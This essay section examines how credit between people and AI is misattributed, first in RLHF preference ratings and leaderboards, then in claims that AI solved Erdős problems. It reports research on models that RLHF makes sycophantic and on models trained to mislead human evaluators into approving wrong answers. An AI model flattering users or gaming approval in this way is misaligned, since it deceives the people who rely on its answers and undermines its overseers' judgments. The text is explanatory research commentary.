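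The objection is strongest when a solo test is impossible. Some tasks are too hard for either partner alone, so the 2024 meta-analysis had to leave them out. Researchers can also lose the human baseline, as METR did when programmers refused to work without AI. Without a solo test, researchers can still randomly assign people to different models, as Chang and colleagues did, and measure which model helps more. This shows how much difference a better model makes to a team, but not how much of the work either model could do alone.

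## Preference ratings that train and rank models

A wedding speech or advice about a difficult colleague can't be checked against an answer key, so developers show people two replies and ask which is better. They use the votes to train and rank models. The voter has often written the prompt and may have corrected the model. If she credits the model with her own part of the work, her vote will reflect that mistake.

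### From a vote to a reward

Developers commonly turn votes into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every reply a score, called its reward, and assumes that:

Chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The difference between the two rewards is thus the log-odds that A wins, and the right-hand side, called the logistic function, turns it into a probability. Training then takes three steps, which together go by the name of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

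1. People compare many pairs of replies.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a neural network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a reward. They adjust it until its rewards make the recorded votes as probable as possible.
3. They train the chatbot to produce replies with high rewards, while limiting how far it can drift from its original behaviour.

Suppose two replies are equally good, but one repeats an idea from the rater's prompt. She mistakes the idea for the model's insight, which adds 0.8 to that reply's reward in her judgment. She then chooses it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. If other raters do the same, such replies win 69% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.69 ÷ 0.31) = 0.8. That gap matches the raters' choices, but the replies don't differ in quality. If the reply that repeated her idea were worse by 0.5, it would still win 57%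 of the time.

Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. Random mistakes are less harmful in this respect because they pull every comparison towards 50% without favouring one kind of reply.

Training can also magnify the raters' error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that ideal training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), where β is how strongly the training favours high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a model returns the user's idea in half of its replies before training, and the replies are otherwise equal, the proportion rises to 69% when β is 1, 92% when β is 3 and 98% when β is 5. ELIZA returned its users' words because its rules did little else, but a modern model might do so because raters preferred those replies.

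### A hypothesis with few direct tests

Raters may credit a model with what they put into the prompt or corrected during the conversation. Direct tests of this hypothesis seem to be rare. Shapira and colleagues propose, but do not test, a closely related "author-coupling conjecture", which predicts that votes from people who wrote the prompts will produce more sycophantic models than votes from independent raters.

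Their reasoning also differs from the hypothesis. They expect a rater who shares the misconception in a prompt to favour a reply that confirms it. This can happen without any mistake about who had the idea, because a user may know that it was hers and still be pleased to see it repeated.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Volunteers would write prompts containing an idea of their own, then choose between a reply that develops it and an equally good reply that develops a different one. A second group with similar opinions, who had not written the prompts, would compare the same replies. Everyone would then say who had introduced each idea. If misattributed credit is responsible, the volunteers should favor replies that develop their own ideas more than the second group does, and this difference should come mainly from volunteers who credit the model with those ideas.

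Raters usually vote within minutes, so they should forget less than the writers in the AI Memory Gap experiment, who answered questions about their ideas six days later. But people can lose track of their own judgments quickly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI replies and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant praised a rejected reply as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

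The swaps came after the vote, so a company that stored the original click would still have had the right label. Wu's experiment is better evidence that raters' written explanations are a poor check on their votes. The votes are not very stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply 74% of the time if they had called it much better, and 59% of the time if they had called it slightly better.

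Developers may not notice such errors. When Wu flipped 10% of the votes in a training set at random, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. It took flipping 16% of the votes to halve the average gap between the smaller model's rewards for chosen and rejected replies, and 33% to halve the larger model's gap.

### How much preference data favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives more evidence that raters sometimes reward sycophancy. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label how the two replies in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and used those labels to predict which reply raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs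 was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed with the misconception convincingly. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the explained correction almost half the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts. The crowd workers had not written the prompts, so their mistakes cannot be explained by their crediting the model with their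 own ideas.

The models in that study are now several generations old, but Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked at the votes again in a large 2026 study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They graded replies from HH-RLHF and two other datasets on a scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. They also judged whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

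| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters have a weak overall preference for agreement, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. This is decent evidence that raters don't simply reward flattery. However, a reward model could still learn from those cases to favor agreement even when the user is wrong.

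The last row shows that Chatbot Arena's voters, who write their own prompts, strongly preferred agreement even when a moral claim was invalid. The author-coupling conjecture predicts this. But HH-RLHF had the larger gap overall, and the datasets differ in topics, models and instructions to raters, so the comparison supports the conjecture only weakly.

Reward models sometimes favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user asked a factual question and suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then generated several ordinary replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts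 and fell on the others.

### How people rate sycophantic chatbots

Live experiments show more directly how users react. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. They measured each version's accuracy on neutral questions and on questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer. They also had 198 people revise emails with feedback from one of the versions, and an AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5.

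| Version | Accuracy, neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure | Average gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

All four versions had about the same knowledge, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. Another 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version below the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Using these ratings to measure ability would have put the most reliable version last.

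The ratings may reflect the model's tone, because the instructions changed how warm it was as well as how often it agreed. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views on 72–80% of test questions.

Other experiments also find that people like moderate agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality in both imagined situations and live conversations. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the replies became flattering. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) distinguishes excitement, which people associate with good qualities, from obsequiousness, which they do not.

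People may prefer a sycophantic chatbot without thinking it is smarter. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A single vote between two replies can't show whether someone chose a reply because they felt understood or because the advice was useful.

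None of these experiments had people say who had contributed the ideas. They show that raters reward agreement, which would make any misattributed credit more damaging, but they do not show that misattribution occurs.

### Confident wording and wrong answers

Raters also make mistakes unrelated to their own ideas. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to write either assertively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of the replies, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 replies for errors.

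Crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers counted, and they missed more of them in assertive replies. Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. Better replies may also sound more confident, so this correlation alone doesn't prove that a confident tone raises ratings. The comparison with the researchers' error counts is stronger evidence. The models dated from 2023, and current models make fewer obvious errors. That could make a confident mistake harder to notice, but the 2023 data can't establish this.

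If raters reward what sounds right, training on their votes could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and by 14 for programs, while correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers to the story questions that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

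However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. It cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When the researchers fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

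They did not repeat the part with human judges or the programming experiment, whose code also cut off roughly a third of the problems. The original result is therefore weak evidence about normal training, but it still shows what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid raters. Users have the most opportunity to credit a model with something they supplied, because they rate replies to their own messages.

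### Programmers' preferences and their speed

Preferences can also make a useful model look bad. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, some had a model that suggested code as they typed, and others had a chatbot. The time column combines both kinds of help, and the acceptance column covers only code suggestions.

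| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 seconds | not tested | 6.9 |

Programmers without AI needed about 400 seconds per task. CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved programmers time, but those who used it gave it the lowest rating. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and its chat replies were slow. A developer who relied on ratings would have chosen the smaller CodeLlama, which saved no time.

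Most groups had roughly 25 to 35 people, so the differences are uncertain. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models was not. All these models are obsolete, and programmers now often give whole tasks to agents that run and test their own code, so the acceptance rate for individual suggestions matters less. But people can still dislike a model for reasons that barely affect the finished program.

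### Human ratings that an AI wrote

A rater may also paste both replies into a chatbot and submit its choice. The dataset then records the chatbot's judgment as a person's, and the rater gets credit for it.

It is unclear how often this happens. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites a study whose title says crowd workers "widely use" language models for writing tasks. Choosing between two replies takes much less effort than writing, so raters may have less reason to cheat, although long replies on difficult subjects could tempt them.

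The effect on a reward model can be considerable. Suppose people are evenly split between two styles of reply, while a popular chatbot chooses the first style 80% of the time. If 30% of the votes secretly come from the chatbot, the first style wins 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59% of comparisons. The reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.36 between the styles, and its developers take this for a human preference. If they test an AI judge against these votes, the judge will also appear to agree with people more than it does.

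Common quality checks could easily miss raters who consult a chatbot. Hosking and colleagues included replies to the wrong prompt to catch inattentive workers, but a chatbot would probably spot the mismatched replies too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, excluded comparisons on which raters disagreed strongly. Raters who all consulted the same chatbot would tend to agree, so this filter would keep their ratings.

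Many developers openly use AI judges, which avoids misattributing the votes, but AI judges have their own weaknesses. When Wu told 15 models which reply they had chosen and pressed them to change their choice, a typical model switched about 91% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges grade replies for qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, then trained a small model on the grades. That model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that put less emphasis on those qualities.

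### Leaderboards made from conversations

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting and learns the models' names only afterwards. All visitors' combined votes determine each model's place on a leaderboard.

Hiding the names prevents visitors from voting for a model's reputation, but it doesn't remove the visitors' own contribution to the replies. Suppose one model solves 60% of certain problems on its first attempt and another solves 80%. If a visitor sends both the same follow-up and it fixes three quarters of each model's errors, the models end up solving 90% and 95%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5 because the weaker model had more errors to fix. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama shrank similarly in the ChatBench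 data. Visitors can allow for this if they remember which model they had to correct, but not if they judge only the latest replies.

Most votes probably come too early for corrections to matter. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons from Compar:IA, a similar French site, and found that only 11.3% contained more than one user message at the time of the vote. In single-message comparisons, a standard increase in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% in longer conversations. People may pay more attention to content as a conversation goes on, although the users and topics in the two groups may also have differed from the start.

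An idea in the user's first prompt, on the other hand, could affect any vote. This would change the ranking only if some models return users' ideas more often than others. If a model has the 69% win rate from the earlier example in one comparison out of ten and wins half of the rest, it wins 51.9% overall. If all models return users' ideas equally often, the ranking stays the same, but training on the votes would still encourage them to do it.

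Length and layout can influence votes without people realising it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), longer replies got higher ratings, and length had almost three times as large an effect as lists and headings. The survey of what people wanted from an AI did not include length.

Visitors' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even among votes from the same visitor, identified by network address. People had become harder to please, so absolute ratings would have suggested that the models were getting worse. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes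 that picked a winner.

A leaderboard can also mislead because of how companies use it. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), other researchers found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Some of the best version's advantage is then likely to be luck. *Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users. That seems too strong, since raters also favour truthful replies, but a high rank does not measure how well a model works unaided.

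### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to use raters who did not write the prompt. HelpSteer3-Preference did this for programming and multilingual questions, which came from conversations that users had shared publicly. Such raters cannot mistake their own idea for the model's. They can still share the user's misconception, and Sharma and colleagues' results with crowd workers show that a persuasive error may fool even raters who don't share it. Independent raters also know less about what the user wanted. For example, they would not know which joke in a speech will offend the user's uncle.

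Developers can avoid ratings altogether when a program can check the result, for example by running code or verifying a proof. Flattery and confident wording then give an answer no advantage, but the check may be incomplete. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, so a rewarded program could still fail on harder inputs. Even a perfect check would not separate the model's contribution from the user's, since an answer may pass only because the user corrected an earlier version. To measure what the model contributed, the developer also has to check the answer it gave before the correction.

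Rewarding whole conversations could help with this, because the reward can reflect how many corrections a model needed. It also discourages replies that please the user now but cause trouble a few messages later. *RLHS* (2025) uses a related method that collects feedback after simulating what happens next. But a single reward for the final outcome also credits the model for the user's good ideas. A model could get a higher reward by working with competent users, or by getting them to do the difficult part. Comparing several conversations that start from the same point would cancel some of this if the user gave equal help in each, but real users don't, because they react to what the model says.

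Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the earlier example, this penalty is exactly 0.8, the amount the raters had wrongly added. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know that the belief is false. Without knowing whether the belief is false, it would also lower the reward for confirming a correct diagnosis.

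For credit in particular, a simpler check is to generate the replies again without the user's idea and see whether the model still produces it. This requires generating twice as many replies and works only when the idea can be separated from the question. That is easy with a guessed diagnosis but much harder when the user's insight was to ask the question at all.

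## The Erdős problems and the reporting of who did what

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of problems, mostly about whole numbers, networks and arrangements of points. He often promised a cash prize for a solution. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems for his own use and put the list online. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how the site became a meeting place for professionals and amateurs, and later an informal test for AI models.

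Each problem on the site has a status, usually "open" or "solved". "Open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. For a famous problem, this is good evidence that nobody has one, because mathematicians would have heard about a solution. It is much weaker evidence for an obscure problem, since someone may have answered it without knowing that Erdős had asked. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper settles problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have noticed that it does.

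An AI system can therefore get a problem's status changed either by proving something new or by finding an old paper. These are different abilities, and the new status doesn't show which one the system used.

### The October 2025 claim

In October 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search for existing solutions to problems on Bloom's list. The first public posts about this were modest. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised the model's literature search and gave the example of problem 339, which the model found had been solved about twenty years earlier. Sellke then reported finding solutions to ten problems listed as open, and partial progress on eleven others.

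Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, passed on the news in stronger terms. According to The Decoder, he wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which he described as open for decades. He called problems that had been listed as open "unsolved", and in his version readers could as easily take "found" to mean "worked out" as "looked up".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

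Weil's wording credited GPT-5 with the work of the mathematicians who had written those papers. It also left out Sawhney and Sellke, who ran the search, and Bloom, who had tracked down the problems and often had to work out what Erdős meant by them. GPT-5 contributed the search, which was useful because a paper that answers one of Erdős's questions may use different terminology and never mention him. In their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke note that mathematicians had wasted much effort on problems somebody had already solved.

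The ten problems were therefore evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature well, but almost no evidence that it could prove new theorems. Readers who believed Weil's post overrated the model's mathematical ability, while anyone who dismissed the episode as hype would have missed how useful the model was as a research assistant.

### Tao's caveats and the trade-off he saw in January

Two months later Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to number 333, which they believed was the first problem that a language model had solved autonomously before any human had. Within hours, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto acknowledged the error and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

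By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. A second AI system, Aristotle, wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), which the software engineer Nat Sothanaphan wrote with a lot of help from ChatGPT, calls problem 728 the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution known.

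Even here, "autonomously" leaves out some human skill. Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. This gave the model no information about the solution, but it required knowing how the model behaves, and a less experienced user might have got nothing.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. He warns readers that the problems differ enormously in difficulty, that an "open" label is provisional until someone has searched the literature, and that people announce successes far more often than failures. Tao (2026) similarly complained in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave out how many attempts there were, how much people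 helped, how much computing it took, and how much of the solution was already in print.

In January 2026 Tao also described a trade-off between how much the AI had done and how difficult or new the result was. He sorted the solutions so far into four bands:

| What the AI did | What the result was like |
|---|---|
| Solved the problem alone | Short and mostly standard, often with a similar proof already in print |
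| Modified an existing solution | An improvement, such as turning a partial solution into a full one |
| Supplied key calculations or steps to people | Moderately complicated and new |
| Helped with code, references or pictures | A difficult research paper, mostly by traditional means |

While this pattern held, a reader who saw a headline about an AI solving an Erdős problem could infer that the problem was probably either easy or solved mostly by people.

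### Problem 1196 and the unit distances

The pattern began to break in April 2026, when Price got ChatGPT to solve problem 1196. The problem, which Erdős posed in 1966, asks how large a *primitive* set can be, a set of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. Castelvecchi reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) that mathematicians who had tried the problem began by translating it into the language of probability. ChatGPT solved the problem in its original terms, and Tao thought the solution implicitly revealed a link between numbers and probability. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

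Price has no formal training in mathematics beyond school, according to Castelvecchi, although Quanta says that he studied some at college. He says he can't verify the solutions he gets. He gives each one to a fresh copy of the chatbot, has it look for mistakes, and repeats this until the result looks workable. His success is hard to explain in the way Pfungst explained Clever Hans, because a questioner who can't recognise the right answer can't steer the model towards it. Barreto had the proof checked in Lean and helped to find experts, several of whom joined him and Price as co-authors of a paper. The experts did a lot to make the proof understandable, but the surprising idea came from ChatGPT.

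On 20 May OpenAI announced a much more important result. Suppose you place *n* points on a flat surface and count the pairs exactly one unit apart. Points evenly spaced along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and clever grids give somewhat more. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, with the count never exceeding *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, explains that the model constructed its arrangements with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field. For some fixed exponent above 1, and for arbitrarily large *n*, these arrangements have more pairs than *n* raised to that exponent.

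Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a simplified version with their comments. One of them, Tim Gowers, said that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended accepting it "without any hesitation". According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Bloom also signed the verification, seven months after correcting Weil.

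People improved the result within weeks, and the number theory the model used came from earlier mathematicians. Neither fact takes much credit away from the model, since the same is true of most good human papers. The disproof doesn't fit any of Tao's four bands, because the AI found the decisive argument for a famous problem and people mainly checked and explained it.

### Successes without a list of failures

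eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems. A single proof shows that the model can solve at least one hard problem, however many others it failed on. But estimating how often it succeeds requires the number of attempts. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which an unreleased version of its Astra model settled or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI gave a cost of less than $2,000 for each one, but not the number of problems on which it had spent $2,000 without success.

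*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a test that recorded models' failures as well as their successes. Bloom chose 65 open problems that he considered among the hardest and most interesting, and split two of them to give 68 conjectures. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They worked without human help or internet access, and had to write a proof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. The results may understate all five models' ability, because a model can have a correct argument and still fail to translate it into Lean.

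The researchers made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model resolved five conjectures. One was problem 1, which it disproved. That problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. An announcement of only these five results would have been true and impressive, but it would have omitted the cost of more than $220,000 and the 172 failed attempts on other conjectures.

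Even when a team discloses how many problems its AI attempted, the number it reports as solved needs careful reading. In May a DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine were formal statements covering only seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of these. For the other three, it had settled some of the parts, a variant, or one reading of an ambiguous question.

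Later results have made Tao's January pattern even less useful for judging difficulty. In October, Liu reports, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems and named no human author. About half were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found by working with Claude. A reader can no longer guess from a result's difficulty how much of it an AI produced.

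### How 700 problems became four solutions

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), first published by Google DeepMind in February, is the most detailed account of failures from an AI company. It introduced Aletheia, a system built on the Gemini model. One part of Aletheia generates a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it. These steps repeat until the checker approves the solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

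In early December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. The table shows what happened to them.

| Stage | Remaining | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 | |
| Potentially correct answers | 212 | Aletheia returned no answer it judged potentially correct |
| Answers people could grade | 200 | 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended |
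| Technically correct | 63 | 137 were fundamentally flawed |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 50 answered an unintended reading, often a trivial one |
| New, as far as the team could tell | 4 | 9 had solutions in the literature |

Of the nine answers that were not new, five pointed to a published solution. In the other four cases, Aletheia produced its own proof, but people later found that somebody had already solved the problem. Of the four new answers, two solved a problem completely and two solved one part of a problem. DeepMind's own experts thought none was enough for a research paper, although one led to a more general result that was.

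A headline writer could report 63, 13 or 4 correct answers, and a success rate of 31.5%, 6.5% or 0.6%, depending on which row they count and which row they divide by. The 6.5% matters most to a mathematician who has to read Aletheia's answers, since it means reading about 15 to find one that is useful. The relevant figure for how often the system solved a supposedly open problem for the first time is 4 out of 700.

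People did most of the filtering after the second row. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant areas, first narrowed down the 212 answers, and specialists then examined the remaining ones. They also corrected minor inaccuracies in some solutions. Without this work, nobody would have known which four answers to announce. The fuller account of the experiment, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026), has a suitably cautious title.

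But people graded the answer that Aletheia returned for each problem, and rejecting a bad one didn't lead to another attempt. A user who rejects five answers to one question and accepts the sixth, by contrast, gives the model six attempts. The graders may also have rejected some correct answers, because the first group worked quickly. Human selection determined which successes DeepMind could report, but probably did little to produce them.

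It is harder to rule out a debt to earlier authors. The team read Aletheia's logs to check that it had not copied the four rediscovered proofs, but Aletheia may have absorbed the ideas in training, a danger Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". One of the four, problem 397, is nearly identical to a question in a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

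The software around the model also deserves some credit. DeepMind gave the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered correctly to Gemini Deep Think, a simpler system with the same underlying model. Deep Think solved eight of them, using about twice as much computing power per problem as Aletheia. This comparison favours Aletheia because it leaves out any problems that Deep Think could have solved but Aletheia could not.

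### A scale of autonomy and novelty

Feng and colleagues argue that the public has trouble interpreting such results because very few people can evaluate them. They also say that AI companies benefit from exaggerating what their systems did, and that mathematicians get more attention if they overstate the AI's part in their own work.

Their proposed remedy is to label every AI-assisted result on two separate scales. They took the idea from the standard levels for self-driving cars. The first scale is the *autonomy level*, meaning how much of the result the AI produced without human help:

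| Level | Who produced the mathematics |
|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produced the core, and the AI made minor contributions |
| C, collaboration | Both contributed something essential |
| A, essentially autonomous | The AI produced the core without essential human intervention |

The second scale runs from 0 to 4 and rates the result regardless of who produced it. Level 0 is negligible novelty, level 1 is minor novelty and level 2 is anything publishable in a respectable research journal. Level 3 is a major advance that meets the standard of the five leading general journals, and level 4 is a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

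DeepMind rated its four new Erdős answers A0 or A1. It rated a paper that calculated *eigenweights*, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry, A2 because Aletheia had generated all the paper's mathematics. The team rated none of its results above level 2 and knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. The unit-distance disproof apparently reached level 3 about three months later, if Gowers's opinion of it is right and OpenAI's account of the model's role is complete.

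Separating the two scales prevents the confusion that a phrase like "AI solves decades-old problem" can cause. The label A0 means that the machine did the work and that the work was easy. The October 2025 claim would have been hard to make with these labels, because someone would have had to assign a level of novelty to proofs that other people had published.

However, the autonomy level is less precise than it looks. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI contributes no mathematics of its own, Feng and colleagues label the result H, even if the research would never have happened without the conversation. The AI's marginal contribution could then be very large, but the labels describe who produced the mathematical content, which is easier to establish than what would have happened without the AI. Level C is also very broad. It includes a paper in which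 Aletheia supplied the overall strategy and people worked out the rigorous proof, roughly the reverse of the usual arrangement.

### The interaction card for FirstProof

Letters and numbers can't show what people typed, so the team also proposed a *human-AI interaction card*, a short chart of who did what, in order, with a link to the full prompts and outputs. DeepMind used one for FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that a group of mathematicians released on 5 February 2026. The mathematicians had already solved all ten but not published the proofs, and they gave everyone until 13 February to try.

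The card has four entries. A person gave Aletheia the problems verbatim, and Aletheia responded. A person then gave the response to Gemini Deep Think with a fixed prompt to check the proof and format it as a paper, and Deep Think produced the final text. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody intervened while the systems generated their solutions, not even to ask for clarification. A majority of the experts consulted judged six of the ten problems solved.

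The card leaves out that DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia and then chose a preferred answer to each problem. Both versions returned nothing for four of the problems. For the other six, the experts' verdicts were as follows:

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
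| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| Total correct | 4 | 5 |

Credit for the headline figure of six therefore belongs to the two versions plus someone who could choose between them. Feng, Jung and colleagues acknowledge in the text that the choice drew on their own expertise, and that selecting among attempts can give a huge advantage that has little to do with what the AI can do. Someone who saw only the card would assume there had been a single run.

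The team that built Aletheia also filled in the card and organised the grading, and some of the graders had ties to Google. A later independent check, reported in *RMA* (2026), mostly supported the graders' verdicts. Experts who did not know which system had produced each answer unanimously accepted five of the six and found the other inconclusive.

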